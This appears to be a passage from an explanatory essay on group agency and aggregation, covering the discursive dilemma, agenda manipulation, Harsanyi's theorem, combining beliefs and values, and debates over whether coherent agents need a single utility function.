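Voting on the premises can even lead a group to a decision that every member opposes. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own their company and are considering giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that they should do it only if the danger is serious, the protection would work, and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims, so every claim has a majority behind it, but all three workers oppose the sacrifice. If they vote on the premises first, the company makes the sacrifice anyway. The group also needs to agree on which claims are the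 premises, and people who start from different convictions may not.

If the judges vote on the conclusion first, the verdict respects their opinions about the outcome, and the defendant is found not liable. But then the court can't explain its verdict by saying there was no contract or no breach, because most judges think there was a contract and most think there was a breach. If it has to give reasons, it must overrule a majority on one of these premises.

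A group can also settle questions one at a time and let its earlier answers bind it. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit 2003) describes a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September on whether to spend more elsewhere. Two of its three members oppose higher taxes, but one would cut other spending to pay for defence, and the other would cut defence to spend more elsewhere. The third would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member is consistent, but majorities oppose higher taxes and want more spending both on defence and elsewhere. If its earlier votes bind the party, it must reject more spending elsewhere in September, even though most members want it. If it had voted on other spending in June, it would have had to reject the defence increase instead.

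The party could reopen old decisions whenever they got in the way, but Pettit points out that nobody would take such a party's commitments seriously.

Restricting the range of members' views can also prevent inconsistency. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves that majority voting gives consistent results when the members' judgments show unidimensional alignment. This means that the members can line up so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side and those who say no are all on the other. The three judges cannot line up this way. If Judge 2 denied both premises, though, they could stand in the order 3, 1, 2, and the court would find that there was a contract but no breach, and so no liability. That is the opinion of Judge 1, who is in the middle. With an odd number of members, the majority always agrees with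 the middle member, so the group's judgments are consistent if that member's are.

The economist Duncan Black published a similar result for rankings in 1948. Leeds, York and Hull lie roughly from west to east, and the cycle arises because Director 3 prefers both ends to the middle. If Director 3 ranked York above Leeds, York would beat both other sites. This way of avoiding a cycle depends on what the members happen to think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to a pattern that avoids cycles, but no rule can guarantee it.

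Alternatively, the court could defer to experts. If Judge 1 is the authority on contracts and Judge 2 on the facts of the alleged breach, the court accepts a contract on Judge 1's word and a breach on Judge 2's. It then finds the defendant liable, although each expert alone would have found the defendant not liable. If they swap roles, the court rejects both premises. Deferring to experts gives up anonymity and systematicity, and it requires the members to agree on who the experts are. It also guarantees consistency only if the experts' questions are logically independent, since otherwise their answers can contradict each other.

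A group that lets one member decide everything is as consistent as that member, but it doesn't use what the others know. List and Pettit also describe a weaker version, in which someone steps in only when the votes produce a contradiction. They compare this with company directors, who have the authority to keep the company's positions consistent but may face a shareholder revolt.

Finally, a group can leave some questions unanswered. A group voting on *k* questions never contradicts itself if it accepts only the claims that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members accept. With three questions, that is more than two-thirds, so a court of three would have to be unanimous. This court couldn't decide any of its questions, because the judges don't all agree on any of them. List and Pettit think few groups could get anything done this way.

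### Who sets the order

Some of these procedures give a lot of power to the person who chooses them. Suppose that the court votes on two of its three questions and lets logic answer the remaining one:

| Questions the court votes on | Answer that follows | Whose opinion the court adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Contract (yes) and breach (yes) | Liable | Judge 3's |
| Contract (yes) and liability (no) | No breach | Judge 1's |
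| Breach (yes) and liability (no) | No contract | Judge 2's |

A presiding judge who chooses which questions the court votes on can make it adopt any of the three opinions without changing anyone's vote. The judges can also manipulate the result through their votes. If the court decides the premises first, Judge 1 can free the defendant by falsely voting that there was no contract.

The board is open to the same kind of manipulation. If it votes on two sites first and then on the winner against the remaining one, the site that enters last always wins. For example, Leeds beats York and then loses to Hull, so a chair who wants Hull can get it by scheduling it last.

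A chair can even lead the board to choose a site when every director prefers another one. Suppose there is a fourth site, in Derby, which every director ranks just below York. The board starts with York. The chair proposes Leeds, which beats York, then Hull, which beats Leeds, and then Derby, which beats Hull because Directors 1 and 2 prefer it. Each vote is two to one, and everyone votes honestly. The board chooses Derby although all three directors prefer York, so this sequence of majority votes violates even the Pareto condition.

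### Does the group have a view of its own?

Pettit uses the discursive dilemma to argue that some groups have minds of their own. A group with a purpose has to judge how to pursue it, and its accumulated judgments eventually imply an answer that most members reject. If the group follows the majority, it contradicts itself, and it can't pursue its purpose effectively with conflicting judgments. If it stays consistent, it holds a view that most members don't share. Pettit concludes that a group that reliably stays consistent in this way, and acts on the resulting judgments, is an agent distinct from its members.

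Whichever procedure the judges use, a court that answers every question consistently must go against a majority of them on at least one. A group can avoid this only if its members' views happen to produce consistent majorities or if it leaves some questions open.

A sceptic can reply that these cases show only a procedure, not a mind. A clerk could collect the judges' votes on the premises, apply the law and write "liable" on a form without anyone supposing that the court believes anything. A group that chose its policies by lottery could also end up with one that every member opposes, and nobody would call that policy the group's opinion. The sceptic can add that the court's supposed view is just Judge 3's. That point doesn't apply to the workers, because if they vote on the premises first, the company accepts that the danger is serious, the protection would work and the loss is bearable,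 and no worker believes all three.

The sceptic is right that disagreement between a group and its members proves little by itself. But Pettit also requires the group to keep its judgments over time, draw conclusions from them and give them up when the evidence contradicts them. He contrasts a political party with the general public. A poll may find that one majority wants lower taxes and another wants more spending on everything, even if each person is consistent. The public has no way of checking these opinions against one another, so it makes no sense to accuse it of breaking its word, whereas a party that announced the same programme would have to defend it. By this standard, a panel of judges that sits once and disbands has only a procedure, while a court that relies on its past rulings in new cases, and sometimes overturns them, has something that works much more like a set of beliefs.

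The sceptic can still say that the members do all the thinking, since a person has to notice in September that the party has already promised not to raise taxes. Pettit, like List, accepts that the members and their procedure together determine what the group thinks, so his argument doesn't rule out explaining the group in terms of them. He also admits that such groups reason slowly and on few subjects, and calls them persons of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety".

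*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* proposes testing whether the US Supreme Court has a mind of its own by looking at how later cases use its rulings. When the Court faces a discursive dilemma, its ruling can include a rationale that most justices support and premises that only a minority support. If both carry equal weight in later cases, the paper would count this as a sign of a group mind. If the majority's rationale carries more weight, the justices' individual views would be a simpler explanation of the Court's position. Equal weight might not persuade sceptics, though, because later judges could be following a convention about how to read precedents.

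## Combining members' values and beliefs into one goal

Arrow's theorem applies to groups that know only how their members rank the options. A ranking doesn't show whether a director slightly prefers Leeds to York or would resign over the choice. A group that can also measure how strongly its members feel has another way to form a consistent goal.

Gambles can measure how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Suppose Amy and Ben own a firm and have to choose a site. Amy likes Leeds best and Hull least, so we give Leeds 10 and Hull 0 on her scale. If she is indifferent between York for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of Leeds and a 40% chance of Hull, then York gets 6, the expected utility of the gamble. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that such a scale exists for anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions. The scale's zero and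 unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, used such numbers to show what a group's goal must look like. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the theorem with these assumptions:

- Every member maximises expected utility.
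- The group does too.
- They all use the same probabilities.
- The group satisfies the Pareto condition. It is indifferent between two options if all its members are, and it prefers one option if at least one member does and nobody prefers the other.

The group's utility function *W* is then a weighted sum of the members' utility functions,

*W* = *a*₁*U*₁ + *a*₂*U*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ + *b*,

where the weights *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are positive and *b* is a constant.

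This is because, by the Pareto condition, the group must be indifferent between two options whenever every member is, so *W* can depend only on the members' utilities. A coin toss between two options gives each member the average of their two utilities, and must give the group the average of its two utilities. A weighted sum has this property, but a product doesn't. If one option gives Amy 4 and Ben 0, and another gives Amy 0 and Ben 4, both products are 0, but a toss between them gives each person 2, for a product of 4.

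Suppose Amy and Ben value the sites as follows:

| | Leeds | York | Hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy's utility | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben's utility | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Firm, equal weights | 10 | **13** | 10 |
| Firm, Amy's weight doubled | **20** | 19 | 10 |
| Firm, Ben's weight tripled | 10 | 27 | **30** |

They rank the sites in opposite orders, so a vote on any pair ends in a tie. The weighted sum picks York as long as Amy has between a third and about 64% of the weight. If she has more, the firm goes to Leeds, and if she has less, it goes to Hull. The result also depends on how strong their preferences are. If both had valued York at only 3, neither ranking would change, but York would lose under any weights.

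Whichever weights the firm uses, its preferences can't be circular, because it gives each site a single number. So a group whose members want different things can have a coherent goal, as long as it settles on weights and keeps them. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if a group only nearly satisfies the Pareto condition, its utility is still approximately a weighted sum.

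### Where the weights come from

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If we multiply Ben's utilities by 10 and divide his weight by 10, the firm makes exactly the same decisions, so his weight means nothing until someone decides how a unit of his utility compares with a unit of Amy's. Ben's choices between gambles can show how he values Leeds relative to Hull, but they can't show how his gain compares with Amy's loss.

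Harsanyi accepted in 1955 that different observers would choose different weights. He later proposed choosing the scales so that all the weights are equal, but Mongin and Pivato say that nothing in the theorem justifies this step. A common convention scores each member's worst option 0 and best option 1. This is easy to apply, but it treats a member who barely cares about the site the same as one whose family would have to move.

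The economist Amartya Sen objected that these utilities may not measure strength of preference at all. Someone who prefers an even chance of $1,000 to a certain $500 may value the second $500 more than the first, or may like taking risks. Mongin and Pivato think the objection exposes a gap in the argument that further assumptions might close.

Sen's objection matters a lot if the sum is supposed to measure the members' welfare. It matters less for coherence, since any fixed positive weights are enough to make the group's goal coherent. But partners who can't agree on how to compare their utilities will probably argue about the weights again. If Amy's share rises from 50% to 70% between Monday and Thursday, the firm switches from York to Leeds without learning anything.

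A group divided into departments might want to reach the same decision whether it combines all its members' preferences directly or has each department combine its members' preferences first. *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (2026) proves that no rule for combining expected-utility preferences can guarantee this and also satisfy a strong Pareto condition. The theorem applies to rules that don't use a common scale to compare different people's preferences.

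For example, a company may put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and add them up:

| | Leeds | York | Hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sales manager | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Second sales manager | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Finance director | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1 | **1.8** | 1.5 |

York wins. But if the sales managers first combine their utilities, they get 1, 0.8 and 1. Rescaling these to run from 0 to 1 gives 1, 0 and 1, which turns the department's slight dislike of York into the strongest the scale allows. Even if the department counts double because it has two members, the totals are 2, 1 and 2.5, and Hull wins.

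### Fair lotteries

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the assumption that a group should maximise expected utility. Suppose a group can either give a prize to Amy or toss a coin to decide whether Amy or Ben gets it. The prize is worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other person. If the group weights Amy's and Ben's utilities equally, the total is 1 whoever wins, so the group must be indifferent between the two options. Diamond thought it should prefer the toss, because that gives Ben a fair chance. But an agent that maximises expected utility can't value a toss between two equally good outcomes more than the outcomes themselves.

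Harsanyi replied that Amy and Ben had already taken part in a "great lottery of life" before anyone knew who would be Amy and who would be Ben, so a second lottery adds nothing. Ben probably wouldn't be satisfied with this reply. His reply also assumes that the chance of being a particular person works like the chance of winning a prize, which later writers dispute.

A better reply is that Diamond's description of the outcomes omits how the group decides. If Amy and Ben care about this, then "Amy wins after a fair draw" and "Amy wins by decree" are different outcomes with different utilities, and the group can prefer the toss while still maximising a weighted sum. But the theory then rules out less, because a fine enough description of the outcomes can make almost any choice look consistent.

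Without a reply like this, a group that likes fair lotteries may have trouble acting on its preference. Suppose the coin picks Amy. The group can now give her the prize or toss again. If it looks only at what can still happen, it will prefer another toss every time and never hand over the prize. To stop, it has to take into account that it has already held a fair draw.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

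Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, show what can go wrong otherwise. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel to the death. Each assigns 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. At 85%, the expected utility of the duel for each man is

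0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.1,

which is better than 0. Both prefer to fight, so the Pareto condition requires the group to prefer it too. Yet whoever wins, their utilities add up to −4.

Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, because the men disagree about which outcome is good and about which is likely, and the two disagreements cancel out. Mongin and Pivato explain that this weakens the case for the Pareto condition because a group can dispute a member's probabilities, even though it has no grounds for calling his tastes incorrect. In the duel, at least one of the men is badly wrong about his chances.

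The same thing can happen when a group chooses its own rules. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes voters considering a two-thirds rule for a proposed amendment. Supporters of the amendment expect to have more than two-thirds of the votes, and so do its opponents. Everyone therefore backs the rule, although they can't all be right about the outcome of the vote.

### Why beliefs and values are hard to combine together

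A group could combine its members' beliefs into group beliefs, separately combine their values into group values, and then maximise expected utility. *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) proves that one member must then dictate the group's beliefs, if the group keeps any belief that all its members share and never chooses an option when another would be better for everyone, judged by each member's own beliefs and values.

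*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) brought the problem closer to Harsanyi's theorem by letting each member have their own probabilities. Under weak Pareto conditions and some technical assumptions, the only solutions are dictatorships, and under a strong Pareto condition there are no solutions.

We can see why by giving Amy and Ben something to disagree about. A bill is before parliament, and Amy thinks it has a probability of 0.8 of passing, while Ben thinks 0.2. The bill has nothing to do with the sites. To respect both partners with equal weights, the firm has to add up their expected utilities, using each partner's own probabilities. A plan that leads to site *x* if the bill passes and site *y* if it fails is then worth

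[0.8 *U*ₐ(*x*) + 0.2 *U*ᵦ(*x*)] + [0.2 *U*ₐ(*y*) + 0.8 *U*ᵦ(*y*)],

where *U*ₐ is Amy's utility and *U*ᵦ is Ben's. If the bill passes, Amy's values count four times as much as Ben's, and the best site is Leeds. If it fails, Ben's count four times as much, and the best site is Hull. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser has one utility function for sites, whatever happens to the bill. No single utility function and set of probabilities can reproduce this sum.

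Both partners would prefer this plan to York, because each expects 8 from it, whereas York would give Amy 6 and Ben 7. But if the firm values each site by adding the partners' values with equal weight, York is worth 13 and the other two sites are worth 10 each, so the plan leads to a worse site whether or not the bill passes.

This is also why relaxing expected utility doesn't help much. Mongin and Pivato report that the conflict remains even if we require only that the group prefer a plan whose outcome is better in every possible case. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds the same conflict for a more general class of preferences, even when the group can treat its members' beliefs flexibly.

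Letting the group withhold judgment does not help either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds a converse to the Pareto condition, under which the group may favour an option only if at least one member does. This pushes the group to consider a wider range of probabilities, while the Pareto condition pushes it towards a narrower one. A group that meets both conditions can respect all its members only if they share a single set of probabilities.

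Mongin notes that some writers responded to these results by giving up the Pareto condition and others by giving up the requirement that the group reason like a single rational agent.

### Averaging beliefs

Gilboa and colleagues weaken the Pareto condition so that the group has to follow its members' unanimous indifference between two options only when the members agree on the probabilities of all the events that matter to those options. They prove that a group satisfies this weaker condition exactly when its utilities are a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted combination of theirs. With equal weights, the duellists' group gives each man an even chance, expects an average utility of −2 from a duel, and rejects it. Amy and Ben's firm picks York. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) derives the same kind of combined belief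 from a condition on individual sovereignty, so the result doesn't depend on one way of weakening the Pareto condition.

But members can agree on a probability for bad reasons. Mongin and Pivato give a numerical example that can be applied to a broken machine. Two engineers both think there is a 49% chance that the fault is in the pump, a 2% chance that it is in the valve and a 49% chance that it is in the motor. One privately learns that the motor works, and the other that the pump works. Each now gives the valve a probability of about 4%. They agree that betting on the valve is a bad idea, so even the weaker Pareto condition requires the group not to do it. Yet their two discoveries together prove that the valve is broken. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses the same problem and calls it "complementary ignorance".

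Averaging also makes groups inconsistent over time. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, adds a third possibility to the duel, that the second man has a superior weapon and would win with it:

| | First man stronger | Second man stronger | Second man better armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man's belief | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second man's belief | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

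Everyone then learns that there is no superior weapon. If the group updates its own beliefs by the standard rule, the first man's chance of winning becomes 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. If the men update first and the group averages the results, it is about 0.72. With the utilities in Dietrich's example, the group favours a duel only if this chance is above 0.8. So the group could plan to fight if there turned out to be no superior weapon, then call the duel off after learning that there was none.

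Dietrich solves this by averaging beliefs geometrically. With two members of equal weight, the group multiplies their probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Both routes then give the first man a chance of about 0.80. Dietrich proves that, under a minimal Pareto condition and a continuity condition, combining values by a weighted sum and beliefs geometrically is the only way for a group to maximise expected utility and also update like a rational individual.

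This method also gives the right answer about the machine. Each engineer has ruled out one part, which makes that part's product zero, so only the valve is left. But any member whose beliefs carry weight can veto a possibility by giving it a probability of zero, which is dangerous when that member is wrong. Geometric averaging also gives up more of the Pareto condition. Dietrich conjectures that a group can keep both his form of rationality and Gilboa and colleagues' condition only if one member dictates the group's beliefs.

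### Weights that follow predictions

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, keeps the full Pareto condition and gives up the group's single utility function. He considers two parties, such as two countries or a couple buying a robot, who build a machine to act for both of them. They know each other's beliefs and still disagree. He proves that a policy which neither party could improve without harming the other must weigh their expected utilities, each calculated from that party's own beliefs, and must change the weights as evidence comes in:

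new weight ∝ old weight × probability that the party gave to what the machine observed.

If Amy and Ben start with equal weights and the bill passes, the new weights are in the ratio

0.5 × 0.8 : 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 : 0.1 = 4 : 1.

The machine now gives Amy's utility function four times the weight of Ben's, and it chooses Leeds. If Amy and Ben had made the same predictions, their weights would have stayed equal, and Harsanyi's formula would apply unchanged.

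The policy works like a bet. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that must divide a cake. Half a cake is worth 20 to each of them and a whole one 30. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure that the tint will be green. Each expects a value of 27 if the whole cake goes to whoever is right, so both prefer that to sharing it for 20. Critch shows that a machine with fixed weights always gives at least one of them a lower expected value than this bet does.

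This is spurious unanimity again. Giving Alice the cake whenever it looks red is better for her than sharing only if the true chance of red is above two-thirds, and better for Bob only if that chance is below one-third. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) argue that a group should endorse a unanimous preference only if some shared belief could justify it for everyone. No shared belief could justify this bet for both Alice and Bob. Critch instead asks what terms the parties would accept. If the machine refuses bets that both want, they may prefer to build separate machines.

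Whether such a machine has stable goals depends on what we count as its goal. It never departs from its original policy, which specifies what to do after every possible observation. Critch points out that it acts like a single agent that is unsure whether Alice is right about both the world and what to value, or Bob is. On this description, the machine updates its beliefs but keeps the same goal.

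But the description is a mathematical convenience, as Critch admits, because a cake's color is no evidence about whose values are right. When the bill passes, Amy and Ben's firm ranks the sites differently even though it has learned nothing about them, unlike a firm that gives up a site because the ground floods. Someone who watched only the first firm's choices between sites would see its goal drift.

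How far the firm's goal drifts depends on the partners' predictions. If Amy gives each of five events a probability of 0.8, Ben gives each 0.2, and all five happen, her weight becomes 1,024 times his, and the firm has in effect adopted her goal. If such events happen half the time and neither partner learns from this, the ratio of their weights is equally likely to quadruple or fall to a quarter each time, and it never settles. If the partners do learn and their predictions converge, the weights stop changing.

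The arrangement also has to hold when members change their minds. Before the vote, Ben expects a utility of 8 from the plan. Once the bill has passed, he gets 0 and would rather go back to York. He can't reverse the decision if a machine that the partners can't reprogram carries out the plan, but in an ordinary firm he can call another meeting to reopen it.

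## Whether a coherent group needs a single utility function

Amy and Ben could stop arguing about weights by giving each partner a veto. Their firm would then move only if neither objected, and because they rank the three sites in opposite orders, it would stay at whichever site it started. No utility function describes this well. If one site had a higher utility than another, the firm would be willing to move to the better one, but one partner would always veto the move. If York and Leeds had the same utility, a slightly lower rent in York would be enough to move the firm there from Leeds, but Amy would still veto it.

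### The exploitability argument

AI safety researchers have long argued that a capable system can't lack a single utility function. Thornley (2023) sets out their argument in *There are no coherence theorems* and then disputes it. The argument uses the idea of a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

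1. Unless an agent acts as if it maximised expected utility, it is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. A sufficiently capable agent will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So a sufficiently capable agent will act as if it maximised expected utility.

For firms, competition supports the second premise, since a firm that keeps giving money away will probably go bankrupt. The board that paid £30,000 to end up with its old site supports the first. But circular preferences are only one way of failing to maximise expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent fits the description exactly when its preferences meet four conditions:

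- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

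Thornley points out that this theorem does not involve losses, so it doesn't establish the first premise. That takes a separate argument that breaking each condition makes the agent lose something. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson tries to give one in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), but Thornley notes that his arguments for the other three conditions assume completeness. His whole case therefore depends on whether an agent with incomplete preferences has to lose something.

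Incomplete preferences are different from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls the second case a preferential gap.

### A committee in which everyone has a veto

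Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, argues that a group can have such gaps without being exploitable. A committee has to share a pizza, and it changes its order only if nobody objects. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms:

| | Cheese | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member's utility | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second member's utility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

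The committee will trade a plain cheese pizza for any other, and a pizza with either topping for one with both. If the choice is between pepperoni and mushroom, it keeps whichever it already has.

No dealer can use a series of trades to return this committee to its original pizza with less money. That would leave both members worse off, so at least one of the trades would have to make a member worse off, and that member would veto it.

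Wentworth adds that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options. Each member ranks every option, and the group prefers one option to another only if no member ranks it lower. The pizza example needs two members, and more complex preferences need more. He left choices under uncertainty as an open problem, but Nau (2006) had already proved something close to an answer in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*. If we drop completeness from a standard set of conditions for such choices, a set of expected utilities represents the agent's preferences, much as if each belonged to a committee member with their own beliefs and values.

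Game theory also shows that a group can avoid being a money pump for outsiders without having one goal. In *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, Nau and McCardle (1990) prove that a group of players avoids this exactly when its members choose strategies that can occur in a correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, players may coordinate through a signal, such as a traffic light, and none of them gains by ignoring it. Two drivers who obey the light can satisfy this condition even if each cares only about getting home first.

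### Why a market's choices depend on its history

Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market. A simple version has two traders, Alice and Bob, who have £60 each. Alice always keeps two-thirds of her wealth in peppers and a third in mushrooms, and Bob does the opposite. They bet £30 on the weather.

| | Alice's wealth | Bob's wealth | Peppers in the market | Mushrooms in the market |
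|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice won | £90 | £30 | £70 | £50 |
| Bob won | £30 | £90 | £50 | £70 |

If world prices are the same whoever wins the bet, the only difference an outsider sees is in what the market chooses to hold. The market has no preference between the two distributions of wealth, because going from either one to the other would make somebody poorer, and that person would refuse.

Economists call a single consumer who can stand in for a whole population a representative agent. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2022), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, say that one whose preferences don't depend on how income is distributed "almost never exists". But if people divide their spending in the same proportions however rich they are, as Alice and Bob do, the market does behave like one consumer for any given distribution of income. This consumer's tastes are a kind of average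 of everyone's, weighted by income. After Alice wins, it spends

3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 7/12

of its money on peppers, which is £70 out of £120. So the market has a utility function at any given moment, but the function changes when wealth changes hands, much as the weights change in Critch's machine.

Wentworth argued in 2019 that this market has coherent goals because nobody can get it to accept a series of trades that ends where it began. It can be coherent without ranking every pair of options, and a full description of its state has to include who owns what.

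### Contracts that fill the gaps

Wentworth later changed his mind, after an argument with Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that members with vetoes can do better by signing a contract, which completes the group's preferences. They imagine two people, David and John, who want to share a pizza:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
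|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David's utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John's utility | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza, and either can veto a swap. A waiter offers to swap it for anchovy, and would then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap because it would lower the pizza's value to him from 2 to 1. If he had allowed it, David would have vetoed the second, which would lower the value to him from 3 to 2. They end up with mushroom, worth 1 to David and 2 to John, when they could have had pepperoni, worth 2 and 3. They have lost nothing they had, but they have missed a guaranteed gain. If each agrees beforehand to give up one veto, both get a pizza they like more.

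In Wentworth and Lorell's own version, offers arrive at random, and each is an offer to swap whatever pizza the pair has. Suppose that half the time the waiter offers to swap mushroom for anchovy, and half the time anchovy for pepperoni. With vetoes, they refuse both offers, so David's expected utility is (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and John's is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. If they sign the contract, they accept both offers, and their expected utilities rise to 2.5 and 2.

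The contract might be unfair if one kind of offer is more common. If the pair holds anchovy three-quarters of the time, the contract lowers David's expected utility from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery. John always gives up his veto, but David gives up his only with probability one-third. The pair then has anchovy as often as it would without the contract, and pepperoni replaces mushroom the rest of the time. David's expected utility rises to 2.75, and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

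This trick works whenever a group prefers one option to another and can't compare either of them with a third. Here the three are pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a group without such a trio already has a utility function, at least if we don't mind whether it swaps options of equal utility. By this standard the committee in the earlier example has one, with 0 for cheese, 1 for either topping and 2 for both. But if the pepperoni pizza could also come with a small free salad, the committee would have such a trio, because the second member would still refuse to give up the mushrooms.

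Wentworth and Lorell therefore see incomplete preferences as unstable, because members who can make binding contracts have a reason to keep filling gaps in the group's preferences until it acts like one utility maximiser. They say their argument isn't fully rigorous. It assumes that members have the same beliefs about future offers, manage to reach a deal, and are short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign contracts. They also jokingly ask why economists who deny that markets have representative agents aren't rich, since anyone who arranged the missing contracts could charge a fee.

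### Do markets really pass up gains?

Soares wrote up his conversation with Wentworth as a stylised dialogue. He suggests that we describe a market as choosing who gets what, instead of choosing total amounts of peppers and mushrooms. Wentworth replies that the market would still pass up certain gains. Suppose someone offers it these two trades:

- Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms.
- Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms.

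Alice refuses the first offer and Bob the second, although together they would give Alice 2 peppers and leave Bob no worse off. Soares answers that sensible traders would accept both, and Alice would then give Bob one of the peppers. If they couldn't pay each other, they could still agree in advance to accept risky offers that were good for both on average, such as a coin flip to decide which of them gains $1,000,000 and which loses $1. Soares concedes that their utility functions alone don't determine how to share the gains, so the traders also need some idea of what is fair.

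In the dialogue, Wentworth accepts much of this but points out that the pancreas and the thalamus won't negotiate side payments over the body's energy supply. Soares agrees that many existing systems are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding certain losses. They still disagree about which kind of system is worth studying. An example from economics supports Soares. According to Sandomirskiy and Ushchev, households that divide their income to maximise the household's welfare behave like a single agent under mild assumptions. Traders on a stock exchange have no such arrangement, and most don't know each other.

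### Planning ahead without filling the gaps

Thornley denies that agents with incomplete preferences have to lose anything. He starts with the money pump that Gustafsson uses to defend completeness. A woman with a Fabergé egg and a dollar swaps both for her wedding album, then swaps the album for the egg alone, and ends up a dollar poorer. Each swap seems acceptable because she can't rank the egg and the album, but her preferences don't require her to make both. She can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Thornley shows that this policy never makes her act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can work out what she would do later.

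A committee would need good records to follow this policy. If its members change every year, the new ones may not know what the old ones turned down, and a dealer could profit from that.

Vetoes already protect David and John from this pump, but not from passing up the pepperoni pizza. Thornley attributes this to a short-sighted rule that compares each offer only with what they currently have. He suggests that they compare whole sequences of trades and reject any sequence if another is at least as good for both and better for one. This rules out keeping the mushroom pizza, because they could get pepperoni instead. It still leaves pepperoni and anchovy unranked.

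The rule was meant for a single agent, though, and two people have an extra problem. Once they have the anchovy pizza, David would rather stop there, so John should agree to the first swap only if David can't veto the second. They still need a binding agreement, but it can cover just this evening's swaps. It needn't settle which pizza they would pick if offered a straight choice between anchovy and pepperoni.

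Wentworth objects that in real life people don't know which offers are coming. Thornley answers that they can use probabilities. If the chance of a later offer of pepperoni is *p*, and David has promised to accept it, then swapping mushroom for anchovy gives John an expected utility of

3*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*,

compared with 2 for keeping the mushroom. David gains from the swap whatever *p* is. John gains if *p* is above one-half, and the pair should then swap. If it is lower, John can refuse without passing up anything that was better for both. And if they had no idea that pepperoni might be on offer, their loss comes from ignorance, and complete preferences wouldn't have told them about it either.

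Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves a more general result about agents that choose among the plans acceptable to them now, and avoid any that was strictly worse than another of those plans at an earlier point. If such an agent also reasons backwards from its last choice, and its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, then its preferences never force it into a sure loss and it never passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about the future. *Let's look for coherence theorems* reaches a similar conclusion. It states precisely the claim that only utility maximisers avoid dominated strategies, and proves that the claim is false in general.

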